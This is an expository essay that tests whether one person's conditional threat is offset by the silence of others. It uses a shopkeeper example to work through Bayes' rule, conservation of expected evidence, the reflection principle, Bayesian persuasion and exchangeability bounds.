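# What a Threat Tells You About Agents Who Have Not Made One

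## The argument about silent agents, and the terms it needs

A conditional threat is a statement of the form "I will do X unless you do Y", where X is bad for the hearer. Extortion relies on conditional threats, and so does much ordinary bargaining, from strike notices to ultimatums between states. To decide how to respond, the hearer needs to estimate how likely the threatener is to do X. That estimate depends partly on how much the threat should change what the hearer believes about the threatener. According to one argument, the silence of everyone who made no threat is also evidence, and it points in the opposite direction, so one person's threat gives the hearer little or no reason to comply.

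A shopkeeper in a small town gets a letter from a resident, A, who says he will break one of her windows unless she closes the shop on Sundays. Here X is the broken window and Y is the Sunday closing. Nearly everyone else in town has said nothing to her about Sunday trading, though any of them might have private views on it. Each of these people is a silent agent, meaning someone who has made no threat to her. A punisher is an agent who will break a window if she opens on Sunday and won't if she closes. There may also be contrary agents, who will break a window if she closes and won't if she opens, such as a bad-tempered person who can only shop on Sundays.

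1. A's letter raises the shopkeeper's credence that A is a punisher. A credence is a degree of belief in the form of a probability.
2. If a threat from someone would raise that credence, then silence from the same person must lower it. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that the credences an observation might leave her with, weighted by how probable each result is, average to the credence she started with.
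3. So the silent agents are less likely to punish her for refusing. In a stronger version, they are more likely to punish her for complying.
4. There are many silent agents and only one A, so together they offset his threat, and she can ignore it.

These four steps are a reconstruction from pieces that appear separately, mostly in forum discussions, and the wording above belongs to no single author. The closest published argument seems to be the "many muggers" defence against Pascal's mugging, which Hiller and Hasan (2023) offer in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger with almost no credibility promises or threatens something so large that it dominates any calculation of expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability). Hiller and Hasan present their defence as a dialogue. The mugger wants Pascal's wallet in an alley where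 several other people are standing, and a passer-by asks Pascal to consider that one of them might reward him lavishly for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so he lets the two possibilities cancel.

Both arguments use bystanders to neutralise the one person who spoke up, but they do so differently. In Hiller and Hasan, the cancelling comes from symmetry, because as far as Pascal can tell, the remote possibilities on the side of refusing are worth as much as those on the side of paying. He doesn't have to infer anything from the silence of the others in the alley. The silent-agents argument does depend on that inference, and on the theorem to justify it, so an objection to one argument may not apply to the other.

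The four steps are attractive partly because threats and silence can both be evidence. If punishers make threats more often than other people do, a threat should raise the hearer's credence that an agent is a punisher, and silence should lower it. The conclusion is also welcome, because anyone who could rely on it would need only arithmetic, not courage, to be immune to extortion. Even a more convincing letter from A would not help him much, because the more reliably punishers write letters, the more reassuring everyone else's silence becomes.

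### How a threat changes a credence

Checking these claims takes numbers. If the shopkeeper has a credence of 1% that A is a punisher, she considers it about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket out of a hundred. Her credence before an observation is her prior, and her credence after it is her posterior. Both terms are relative to the observation, so if another letter comes on Tuesday, Monday's posterior is Tuesday's prior.

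Suppose the town has 1,000 residents besides her. She gives each of them a 1% chance of being a punisher and a 0.1% chance of being a contrary agent. On average, she expects ten punishers, one contrary agent, and 989 people who would leave her windows alone whatever she did, though she cannot say who is which. The example leaves out anyone who would break a window either way, since such a person would give her no reason to prefer opening to closing. Her shop has plenty of windows, and each attacker would break a different one, so the damage adds up.

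She also needs to estimate how likely each kind of agent is to send a threatening letter. Suppose a punisher sends one with probability 0.8, since a warning is an obvious way to get the shop shut on Sundays. Everyone else sends one with probability 0.02, out of malice or in the hope that a bluff will work. A bluff is a threat from an agent who will not carry it out. The 0.02 also applies to contrary agents, though it would be odd for one of them to demand the very thing he means to punish. All these figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

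Now A's letter arrives. Of the ten punishers she expects in the town, eight would write to her. Of the 990 other residents, 2% would write, which comes to 19.8. So a town like this one produces 27.8 letters on average, 8 of them from punishers. Since 8 is 28.8% of 27.8, the letter raises her credence that A is a punisher from 1% to 28.8%.

Bayes' rule is the general form of that calculation. Write $H$ for the hypothesis (A is a punisher), $E$ for the observation (A sends a threat), and $P(H\mid E)$ for the probability of $H$ given $E$. Then

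$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

The bottom line is the total probability of getting a letter from A, whether or not he is a punisher. With the town's numbers the rule gives

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.01}{0.8\times 0.01+0.02\times 0.99}=\frac{0.008}{0.0278}\approx 0.288$$

The shopkeeper needs the chance that a letter-writer is a punisher. This is much lower than the 80% chance that a punisher writes a letter, because people who are not punishers outnumber punishers by 99 to 1, and even a small rate of bluffing among them produces many letters. A's letter is probably a bluff (about 71%), but the shopkeeper should now think him nearly 29 times as likely to be a punisher as she did before she opened it.

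The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from her prior. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For A's letter, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.02, or 40. People often do this calculation in odds because it then takes a single multiplication. The prior odds that A is a punisher are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 40 gives posterior odds of 40 to 99, which is a probability of 40/139, or 28.8%, as before.

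Everything in the argument that concerns A depends on that ratio being greater than 1. If punishers and everyone else wrote letters equally often, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the letter would change nothing. Cheap talk moves the ratio toward 1. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the probability of some fantastic harm really changes much when a stranger makes "a bunch of cheap and familiar statements" about inflicting it.

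The ratio can also fall below 1. Hiller and Hasan think this happens with the mugger in the alley, who claims superhuman powers and wants a wallet. They reason that a being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet, so the attempt to get one is more likely to come from somebody without them, and the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's credence that the mugger has them. The same would happen in a town where the real window-breakers never write first. The shopkeeper there should find a letter reassuring and silence very slightly worrying, and the four steps would give the opposite result.

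There is also a limit on how far any threat can raise a credence. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by the prior shows that the credence grows by a factor of $P(E\mid H)/P(E)$. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so the factor cannot exceed $1/P(E)$, where $P(E)$ is the total probability of receiving the threat. *Pascal’s mugging and Bayes*, another LessWrong post, applies this to a philosopher who tries the mugging on people at philosophical events. If the chance of meeting such a demand there is better than one in a hundred, the demand can multiply the hearer's credence by less than a hundred. If only one person in the world had ever thought of making it, the limit would be a few billion. In the shopkeeper's town, the total probability of a letter from A is 0.0278, which caps the factor at about 36. The actual factor of 28.8 is close to the cap because punishers there nearly always write. The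 cap is useful when threats are common, but it allows almost any increase when they are rare.

The same post, *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, points out that if someone's prior for a stranger's claim is high enough that she ought to pay when he makes it, she may well have to give money to random strangers who never asked. The exception is a case where the stakes only just justify paying. The reason to worry about silent agents therefore exists before anyone makes a threat. The shopkeeper's 1% applied to all 1,000 residents before any of them wrote to her. She could already expect to lose ten windows if she opened on Sundays and one if she closed, so, counting only the windows, she had a reason to close that was worth nine of them.

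Whether A's letter should change what she does is therefore a separate question from whether it should change what she believes. Suppose Sunday trade earns her the price of twelve windows. Before the letter she opens, because twelve is more than nine. After it, even if nothing offsets A's threat, the expected damage from opening rises by only a bit more than a quarter of a window, so she still opens. The same point comes up in the comments on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*. One commenter says that when the stakes are astronomical, a minute change in probability can dominate the decision. The reply is that so small a change can settle the matter only if the considerations on each side were already balanced to within that amount. So the shopkeeper may be right to ignore A simply because the threat adds too little expected damage to change her decision, and this would not show that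 the silent residents had offset anything.

### The claims inside the argument

The four steps conflate three claims about the shopkeeper's evidence. She could accept any one of them and reject the others, so each needs its own test.

One claim is that A's threat is evidence about B, where B is any other resident. To isolate this claim, suppose she has opened A's letter but has not yet looked through the rest of the post, so she does not know whether B has written. The numbers so far don't determine whether her credence that B is a punisher should move from 1%, or in which direction, because they describe each resident separately and don't specify whether A and B are strangers or, say, members of the same church.

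The claim that B's silence is evidence about B is different, because it does not depend on A. The shopkeeper could go through the whole pile, find nothing from B, and draw some conclusion about B even on a morning when A had not written either. The theorem in step 2 concerns this kind of inference. It relates what she would believe about a person if he threatened her to what she would believe about him if he did not.

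The word "offset" in the last step depends on the claim that the total expected punishment stays fixed. Before the post comes, she expects ten broken windows if she opens on Sunday. A's letter raises his own contribution from 0.01 of a window to about 0.288. If the total is to stay at ten, the expected damage from the other 999 residents must fall by the same amount, so her credence in each of them has to drop from 1% to about 0.97%. These drops of about three hundredths of a percentage point per resident are easy to overlook, but they make up the whole offset in the fixed-total version. The stronger version of the argument has a different requirement, that the number of windows she expects to lose by closing must rise from the one she expected before anybody wrote.

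## Conservation of expected evidence

Step 2 of the argument relies on a theorem, and the theorem is correct. Take any hypothesis $H$ and any observation $E$ that may or may not occur. Then

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H\mid \text{not-}E)$$

$P(H)$ is the prior. $P(H\mid E)$ is the posterior if $E$ occurs, and $P(H\mid \text{not-}E)$ is the posterior if it doesn't. $P(E)$ and $P(\text{not-}E)$ are the probabilities assigned to those two results beforehand, and they add up to 1. So the right-hand side is an average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result.

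The proof takes two lines. Either $E$ occurs or it doesn't, so $H$ can be true in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add:

$$P(H)=P(H\text{ and }E)+P(H\text{ and not-}E)$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. So $P(H\text{ and }E)$ equals $P(E)\,P(H\mid E)$, and the same holds with not-$E$ in place of $E$. Substituting both gives the theorem. The proof is valid whatever $H$ and $E$ are about.

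Before the post came, A's letter had a probability of 2.78%, and it would take the shopkeeper's credence that he is a punisher to 28.8%. The probability of no letter was 97.22%. Since a punisher fails to write one time in five, 0.2 of her original 1% belongs to the case where A is a punisher and keeps quiet. Dividing 0.2% by 97.22% gives 0.21%, her posterior if he sends nothing. The average comes out at the prior:

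$$0.0278\times 0.288+0.9722\times 0.0021\approx 0.008+0.002=0.01$$

In an average town of 1,000, eight of the ten punishers write and two don't. Sorting them this way doesn't change how many there are, and the theorem is the same fact expressed in probabilities.

The two possible changes in her credence differ greatly in size. A letter from A raises it by nearly 28 percentage points, while silence lowers it by about 0.8 of a point. The rise is 35 times as large as the fall, but silence is also 35 times as probable as a letter. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), the essay that gave the theorem this name, rearranges the equation to bring out the balance:

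$$0=P(E)\,[P(H\mid E)-P(H)]+P(\text{not-}E)\,[P(H\mid \text{not-}E)-P(H)]$$

Each bracket is a change from the prior. If one is positive, the other must be negative, and the less probable result must produce the larger change. Step 2 relies on this link between threat and silence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, begins his essay with a case where people ignored this constraint. In his *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described the reasoning of the witch trials. A bad life was taken as evidence of guilt, but so was a good one, because witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison were also treated as signs of guilt. Someone watching a single trial would see only one inference from each pair and might find it plausible, but Spee saw both because he heard the confessions of many condemned witches.

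Suppose a judge starts with a 20% credence that a woman is a witch, and would raise it to 40% on hearing that she had led a good life and 50% on hearing that she had led a bad one. His starting credence should be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely he thinks each kind of life is, so it must lie between 40% and 50%. Either his prior or at least one of his updates is therefore wrong. He could consistently start at 45%, but then he would be admitting that he suspected her before he learned anything about her life. Yudkowsky applies the same check to the claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American Fifth Column, a hidden body of saboteurs. Anyone who accepts that claim must treat sabotage as evidence against a Fifth Column.

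He concludes from this that people can look for evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it. If the shopkeeper hires a detective to look into A's past, she may well end up reassured. But she can't design the investigation so that her credence that A is a punisher, averaged over everything the detective might find, is below 1%. If she chooses a more thorough detective to make a clean report more reassuring, a bad report becomes more alarming or more probable.

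### Other forms of the theorem

The theorem is older than Yudkowsky's name for it. The LessWrong wiki lists two other names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. For any uncertain quantity, the expected value now equals the average of the possible expected values after an observation, weighted by the probability of each result. If the quantity is 1 when $H$ is true and 0 when it's false, its expected value is $P(H)$, which gives the version about hypotheses. The law also allows more than two results. The shopkeeper could distinguish no letter, a vague letter and a letter that names a particular window, and the weighted average of her three posteriors would still be 1%.

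The closest principle in philosophy is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) gives a general version, which requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold at some later time. In van Fraassen's example, a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and will revise the figure overnight. If the forecaster's procedures will bring the figure below 20% by morning whatever data arrive, something is wrong with the procedures. For someone whose credences are exact numbers, van Fraassen derives the stronger result that her present credence equals the expected value of her later one.

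He also shows that anyone who changes her credences only by conditioning, which means adopting $P(H\mid E)$ as her new credence in $H$ on learning $E$, automatically obeys the general principle. But people don't always update this way. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that a threatening letter would make her panic and raise her credence to 90% instead of 28.8%. The average of the credences she will actually hold is then about 2.7%, not 1%. This violates the reflection principle but not the theorem, which concerns the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives her.

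Critics raised cases like that of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that steering for the rocks leads to happiness. It seems sensible of him not to let that future opinion affect his present one. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), Christensen and others attacked the principle for having unpalatable consequences. Van Fraassen replied that the case depends on whether Ulysses will still be able to manage his opinions. If he will, he should commit himself now to changing them only for good reasons. If the song will take that ability away, what he shouts from the mast is no longer his opinion, and the principle doesn't apply to it. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle so that it covers only reasonable changes of mind. The dispute doesn't affect the theorem, because a person can compute every term in it from her current credences.

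Economists and probabilists often state the result for a whole series of observations. A martingale is a sequence of quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. The credences of someone who updates by Bayes' rule form a martingale. Suppose a punisher writes to the shopkeeper each day with probability 0.8 and anyone else with probability 0.02, whatever they did the day before. After Monday's letter from A, her credence that A is a punisher is 28.8%. On Tuesday there is a 24.4% chance of another letter, which would raise her credence to 94.2%, and a 75.6% chance of no letter, which would lower it to 7.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the 28.8% she had after Monday's letter, not the 1% she had on Sunday.

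Researchers can test the martingale property against people's actual beliefs. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst notes that when people sort themselves into ideological groups, their beliefs often change in predictable ways, which the property rules out. He criticises the standard rational models of polarisation for failing to account for this predictability, but doesn't conclude that these people are irrational.

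Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the theorem to ask how far one person can influence another by choosing what the other finds out. They call a set of possible posteriors, with its probabilities, "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior. They also prove the converse, that for any Bayes-plausible set, some observation would produce exactly those posteriors with those probabilities. So Bayesian updating requires only that a person's possible posteriors average to the prior.

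### What the theorem leaves open

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 30% and will convict if that reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and must report the result honestly. If the tests reveal the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt 60% of the time, which raises the judge's credence to exactly 50%, so she convicts. Otherwise her credence falls to zero. Her average credence is still 30%, and she knows exactly what the prosecutor has done, but he has doubled the conviction rate.

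The size of each update depends on how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. The theorem doesn't give either frequency. The table keeps the shopkeeper's 1% prior for A and changes only how letter-writers behave.

| A punisher writes with probability | Anyone else writes with probability | Probability of a letter from A | Credence after a letter | Credence after silence |
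|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.78% | 28.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 40.4% | 1.98% | 0.34% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.11% | 91.0% | 0.90% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 79.2% | 0.03% | 4.72% |

In every row, the probabilities after a letter and after silence average to 1%, weighted by how likely each is. In the row where hardly anyone but a punisher writes, a letter is nearly conclusive, while silence barely changes the probability. In the last row, bluffers write most of the letters, and a letter makes it less likely that the writer is a punisher. Someone who knows only that the theorem holds can't tell which of these towns she lives in.

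Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a further constraint on the size of belief changes, but it also concerns averages. They define one measure of how much a person's beliefs move and another of how much less uncertain she becomes, and show that for a Bayesian the two are equal in expectation. Someone whose credences keep swinging widely while she becomes no surer of anything is probably not updating correctly. That might be a useful warning to a shopkeeper who is alarmed by every letter, but she can't use it to work out how much any one letter should change her beliefs.

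The theorem also doesn't require the updates that actually happen to sum to zero. If A writes on Monday and again on Tuesday, her credence rises from 1% to 28.8% to 94.2%, and she has no reason to expect a correction on Wednesday. Before each letter, her credence was more likely to fall than to rise, but it rose both times. Similarly, a gambler who loses ten fair bets in a row has no reason to expect later bets to make up his losses.

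Expecting evidence to favour the truth is also consistent with the theorem. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, examine the average credence in a hypothesis after an observation, assuming that the hypothesis is true. In their example, Alice thinks a die is fair with probability 0.9 and loaded with probability 0.1, in which case a five comes up one time in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, most throws still mislead her slightly, because she has an 80% chance of seeing something other than a five, which lowers her credence that it's loaded to 9.64%. A five would raise it to 11.8%. Weighted by the loaded die's probabilities, her average credence is 10.064%, slightly above her prior. Francetich and Kreps prove that this average can never fall below the prior, and that it equals the prior only when the observation carries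 no information about the hypothesis. None of the colleagues they asked had known the result, though I. J. Good had published a closely related one in 1965 and credited it to Turing.

The effect is much larger for the shopkeeper because letters are better evidence than one throw of a slightly loaded die. If A is a punisher, he writes with probability 0.8, and her average posterior is 23.1%. If he isn't, the average is 0.78%. She doesn't know which applies, so she weights the two averages by 1% and 99%, which brings her back to 1%.

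Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, describe this as a difference between two people. Alice doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true and expects her credence to stay the same on average. Carroll knows that it is true and expects Alice's credence to rise. Both are right, given what they know. But Hart and Rinott warn that Carroll's expectation can reverse if Carroll also knows something more specific. Suppose the 0.8 in the shopkeeper's town arises because four-fifths of punishers always write and the rest never do. A neighbour who knows only that A is a punisher expects the shopkeeper's credence to rise. A neighbour who knows that A is a punisher who never writes can be certain that it will fall to 0.21%, further from the truth than where it started.

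### Common misuses

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski 2019) collects six errors that people make with the theorem or related ideas. The simplest is to think that people can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. Demski gives the example of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. Each day without a counterexample makes her slightly more confident, and she can be nearly sure that tomorrow will be such a day. The small chance that she will stop believing the law entirely balances the likely small rise in confidence. The shopkeeper can likewise be 97% sure, before the post arrives, that she is about to become less confident that A is a punisher. The LessWrong wiki entry invites this mistake when it tells readers who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now, which is right only if they expect a change in that direction on average.

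It is also an error to think the theorem requires an opposite observation, because it balances making an observation against not making it. Demski sometimes asks himself whether he is dreaming, looks around carefully, and concludes that he's awake. The check never returns "asleep", because he hardly ever thinks to perform it when he is asleep. He argues that it still works well, because he only completes it successfully while he is awake.

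So the counterpart of a threatening letter is the absence of any threat from A reaching the shop, for whatever reason, including a failure of the post, rather than a letter in which A promises to leave the windows alone. Suppose half of all letters are lost, regardless of who sends them. A letter that arrives still raises her probability to 28.8%, but an empty letterbox now lowers it to 0.61% instead of 0.21%. If she used the smaller figure, she would be assuming that A wrote no letter, when she knows only that none arrived.

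Demski also warns against discarding evidence because the person presenting it chose it to persuade. He used to ignore arguments from anyone who had settled on a conclusion first, except for mathematical proofs. He now thinks that proofs differ from weaker evidence only in degree, and that ignoring such arguments would absurdly mean rejecting a valid proof from someone who had looked for proofs on only one side. He recommends estimating how convincing a case such a person would be expected to make, and updating on the difference between that and the case they actually make. A resident who wants the shop shut on Sundays will write the most frightening letter he can, whether or not he is bluffing. The letter should worry the shopkeeper only to the extent that it's more frightening than one a bluffer could have written.

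A related mistake is to reason from too broad a category, for example by concluding from the theorem that everyone should trust their own reasoning less because many people who trust theirs are wrong. Demski recommends conditioning on the details, including what the reasoning actually was. He is less sure of his advice on speaking under pressure, but he thinks people go too far if they decide that incentives make anything they say worthless.

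The last item on Demski's list is the belief that someone who can't give a reason for a claim must be wrong. This belief is more defensible than the others, because if hearing a reason would have raised the listener's credence, hearing none must lower it. But her credence drops from the level it reached when she heard the bare claim, and the drop may be small if people often know things they can't explain. Demski thinks that among people who have earned a lot of trust, the usual habit of rejecting unsupported claims will often move the listener's credence in the wrong direction.

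### What the theorem averages

Most of these errors come from balancing an update against the wrong thing. The theorem averages over the possible results of one observation, only one of which can happen. A either writes on Monday or doesn't, so the shopkeeper will never have both posteriors, and one can't cancel the other.

The balance also has to be worked out separately for each hypothesis. A's letter lowers her credence that he's a contrary agent from 0.1% to about 0.07%, because most people who write such letters are bluffers or punishers. A minute rise in the same credence if he doesn't write balances that fall. The fall has no fixed relation to the rise in her credence that he's a punisher, which is balanced by a fall in that credence if he doesn't write.

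The probabilities in the average all belong to one person at one time. A may know that he's going to write, and his neighbour may know what he's like, so neither should expect the shopkeeper's credence to stay at 1% on average, though she should. In her average, the rise in her credence about A if he wrote was balanced by the small fall if he sent nothing. He did write, so that fall doesn't happen, and the other 999 residents don't appear in the equation.

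## Whether one agent's threat says anything about another

The shopkeeper has read A's letter but not the rest of the post. For the offset to work, her credence that any other resident, B, is a punisher must already have fallen from 1% to about 0.97%. The only reason for this in the four steps is conservation of expected evidence.

The theorem does apply here, since the hypothesis can be about B and the observation about A. Write $H_B$ for the hypothesis that B is a punisher and $E_A$ for A's threat:

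$$P(H_B)=P(E_A)\,P(H_B\mid E_A)+P(\text{not-}E_A)\,P(H_B\mid \text{not-}E_A)$$

Now put in her 1% prior for B and the 2.78% probability of a letter from A. Let $x$ be her credence in $H_B$ if A writes, and $y$ her credence in $H_B$ if he doesn't:

$$0.01=0.0278\,x+0.9722\,y$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so conservation alone doesn't settle what A's letter implies about B. If $x$ is 1%, then $y$ is also 1%, and the letter has no bearing on B. If $x$ is 1.28%, then $y$ is 0.992%, and the letter makes B look worse. If $x$ is 0.97%, then $y$ is 1.001%, and the letter makes B look better. The equation also allows 30% and 0.17%, which might be right if A and B were brothers who did everything together. It rules out only the cases where the shopkeeper would think better of B whether or not A wrote, or worse of B either way.

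The argument confuses an average over what A might have said with a balance between A and everyone else. The mistake is easy to make because both involve a threat and silence, but the theorem is about the possibility that A stays silent, not about the silence of other agents.

Gamblers make a similar mistake when they think tails is due after a run of heads. O'Neill and Puza (2004), in *Dice Have No Memories, but I Do*, note that the term "gambler's fallacy", in its broadest sense, covers any belief that opposite deviations will probably even out a departure from expected behaviour. A's letter is a departure towards more broken windows, and anyone who argues this way expects the rest of the town to make up for it. O'Neill and Puza also warn against calling the gambler illogical. Following J. L. Cowan, they point out that his argument may be valid but start from a false premise, so it is useful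 to find out which premise would make his conclusion true. For the shopkeeper, that means asking what she would have to know about the town for A's letter to lower her credence about B.

### Three versions of the town

In each version below she still gives every resident a 1% chance of being a punisher, and the rates of letter-writing are the same as before. Assume too that A's letter bears on B only through what it reveals about A. In other words, if she already knew for certain whether A was a punisher, reading his letter would tell her nothing more about B. Her credence about A after the letter is again 28.8%, so

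$$P(H_B\mid E_A)=0.288\,P(H_B\mid H_A)+0.712\,P(H_B\mid \text{not-}H_A)$$

where $H_A$ is the hypothesis that A is a punisher. The two probabilities on the right depend on how she thinks the residents are connected.

**A known rate.** Suppose long records have convinced her that each resident has a 1% chance of being a punisher, whatever the others are like. The residents are then independent agents, meaning that learning about one doesn't change her credences about the others. Both probabilities on the right are therefore 1%, and so is the result, so A's letter doesn't change her credence that B is a punisher.

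**An unknown rate.** Suppose instead that 1% is only her best guess, because some towns have many more window-breakers than others and she isn't sure which kind she lives in. Call the true rate $\theta$. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, and she uses Beta(1,99), which has an average of 1%. It puts most weight on rates near zero but leaves about a 5% chance that $\theta$ is above 3%.

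If she knew $\theta$, the residents would be independent, and A and B would both be punishers with probability $\theta^2$. Since she doesn't know it, she averages over the possibilities. For a Beta(1,99) distribution the average of $\theta^2$ is $(1\times 2)/(100\times 101)$, and therefore

$$P(H_B\mid H_A)=\frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]}=\frac{2/10{,}100}{1/100}=\frac{2}{101}\approx 1.98\%$$

The corresponding calculation for the case where A isn't a punisher gives

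$$P(H_B\mid \text{not-}H_A)=\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{E[1-\theta]}=\frac{99/10{,}100}{99/100}=\frac{1}{101}\approx 0.99\%$$

Weighting these by 0.288 and 0.712 gives about 1.28%. A's letter makes B look slightly worse, because it is some evidence that she lives in a rough town.

**A known number.** Now suppose she knows that exactly 10 of the 1,000 residents are punishers, though not which ones. If A is one of them, nine remain among the other 999, and B's chance is 9/999, or 0.90%. If A isn't, all ten are among the others, and B's chance is 10/999, or 1.001%. The weighted average is

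$$0.288\times\frac{9}{999}+0.712\times\frac{10}{999}\approx 0.97\%$$

This is the fall that the argument needs.

| What she knows about the town | B, if A is a punisher | B, if A is not | B, after A's letter | B, if A sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The rate is uncertain, Beta(1,99) | 1.98% | 0.99% | 1.28% | 0.992% |
| Exactly 10 are punishers | 0.90% | 1.001% | 0.97% | 1.001% |

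In every row, the last two figures, weighted by 2.78% and 97.22%, average to 1% (allowing for rounding), so conservation of expected evidence holds. Depending on the row, the same letter from the same man leaves her view of B unchanged, makes him look worse or makes him look better.

No resident in these three towns influences any other. O'Neill and Puza complain that people often confuse causal independence with statistical independence, reasoning that because dice have no memory, past throws can't help predict the next one. Past throws can help if the die might be biased. Similarly, A and B are connected in the town with an unknown rate only because the shopkeeper doesn't know the rate. Two shopkeepers in the same town, with different information about it, could correctly move their credences about B in opposite directions.

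### How large the effect on B can be

A single number captures the difference between the three towns. For two yes-or-no facts that have the same probability, the correlation $\rho$ is the probability of one given that the other is true, minus its probability given that the other is false. Between A and B it is zero when the shopkeeper knows the rate, 1/101 with the Beta(1,99) prior, and −1/999 when she knows the number. A little algebra with the weighted average above then gives

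$$\text{change in credence about B}=\rho\times\text{change in credence about A}$$

A's letter raised her credence about him by 27.8 percentage points. One 101st of that is about 0.28 points, and one 999th is about 0.028 points.

*Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect* (O'Neill, 2009) gives the correlation for any Beta($\alpha,\beta$) prior as $1/(1+\alpha+\beta)$. The sum $\alpha+\beta$ works roughly like the number of people she has already checked, so the less she knows about the town, the more one letter should make her suspect everyone else in it. With Beta(10,990), which also averages 1% but reflects far more experience, the correlation is 1/1001 and B rises only to 1.03%. With Beta(0.1,9.9), where the 1% is little more than a hunch, the correlation is 1/11 and B rises to about 3.5%.

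To work out in general how far B could fall, she needs the idea of exchangeability. Agents are exchangeable for her if swapping any of them leaves all her probabilities the same. Formally, if $X_i$ is 1 when resident $i$ is a punisher and 0 when he isn't, every reordering of $X_1,\dots,X_N$ has the same joint distribution. Independent agents with the same rate are exchangeable, but so are some agents who aren't independent. The residents are exchangeable in all three towns, because before the post arrives she has no reason to treat one resident differently from another.

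Mai (2019), in *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors*, notes that the correlation between any two of $N$ exchangeable quantities can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$. The proof is short. Let $T$ be the total number of punishers and $p$ the probability that any one resident is a punisher. The variance of $T$, which measures how uncertain she is about the total, is

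$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=N\,p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

The $N$ residents each contribute $p(1-p)$, and the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs each contribute $\rho\,p(1-p)$. A variance can't be negative, so the bracket can't be either, which gives the bound.

With 1,000 residents, then, her credence that B is a punisher can fall by at most 1/999 of the rise in her credence that A is one. In a city of a million, the limit is about a millionth of that rise. This alone is no objection to the argument, which requires only that the small falls add up. But for them to add up to the whole of A's rise, each of the 999 must be as large as the bound allows, which means the correlation must equal $-1/(N-1)$. Among exchangeable agents, this happens if and only if $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is zero, meaning that she is certain how many punishers there are.

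She may know the total number of punishers only roughly. With independent residents and a known rate, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is 9.9, a standard deviation of about 3.1 punishers. If she knew the total to a standard deviation of 2, the variance would be 4, and a fall in the other residents' probabilities would offset about 60% of the rise in A's. At 3.1 the offset disappears, and above that A's letter makes the others look more likely to be punishers. The Beta(1,99) prior has a standard deviation of about 10. So for A's letter to make the others look better, she must know the total more precisely than she would from knowing the exact rate, which is a demanding condition.

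Bonassi, Stern and colleagues (2014), in *Exchangeability and the Law of Maturity*, work out the effect of the total's whole distribution, not just its variance. They prove that exchangeable agents are independent exactly when the total follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a coin with a known bias. If the distribution is tighter than the binomial, by their definition, each additional resident who turns out harmless makes the next more likely to be a punisher, and if it is looser, less likely.

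Bonassi and colleagues explain this by two opposite tendencies. According to *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (2009), Bruno de Finetti, the probabilist who developed the theory, showed that every finite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of known-number cases. The shopkeeper can therefore always think of the town as having a fixed number of punishers, even if she may not know that number. Learning that A is a punisher raises her estimate of the number, but it also leaves one fewer punisher that B could be.

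Suppose A confesses, so that she is certain about him. In the town with a known rate, her estimate of the total rises from 10 to 10.99. Removing A leaves 9.99 among the other 999 people, so the probability for each of them is still 1%. With the Beta(1,99) prior, her estimate of the total rises to about 20.8, with nearly 19.8 among the other 999. If she already knows the total, her estimate of it can't change, so removing A lowers the number left among the others. The argument about silent agents accounts for this removal but not for what a confession can teach her about the total.

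### Closed groups and open ones

A known number also has to belong to a closed group. Suppose newcomers keep moving to town without limit, and the shopkeeper regards each as one more resident like the others. As $N$ grows, $-1/(N-1)$ approaches zero, so no negative correlation can remain. O'Neill proves that members of an infinitely exchangeable sequence are never negatively correlated, a result he traces to J. F. C. Kingman in 1978. Any uncertainty about the rate makes the correlation between punishers positive.

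*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) uses an urn to show how the closed case differs. If you draw every ball from an urn whose contents are known, the draws form an exchangeable sequence that can't continue because no balls are left. The further an exchangeable sequence could continue, the better a model with an unknown rate approximates it.

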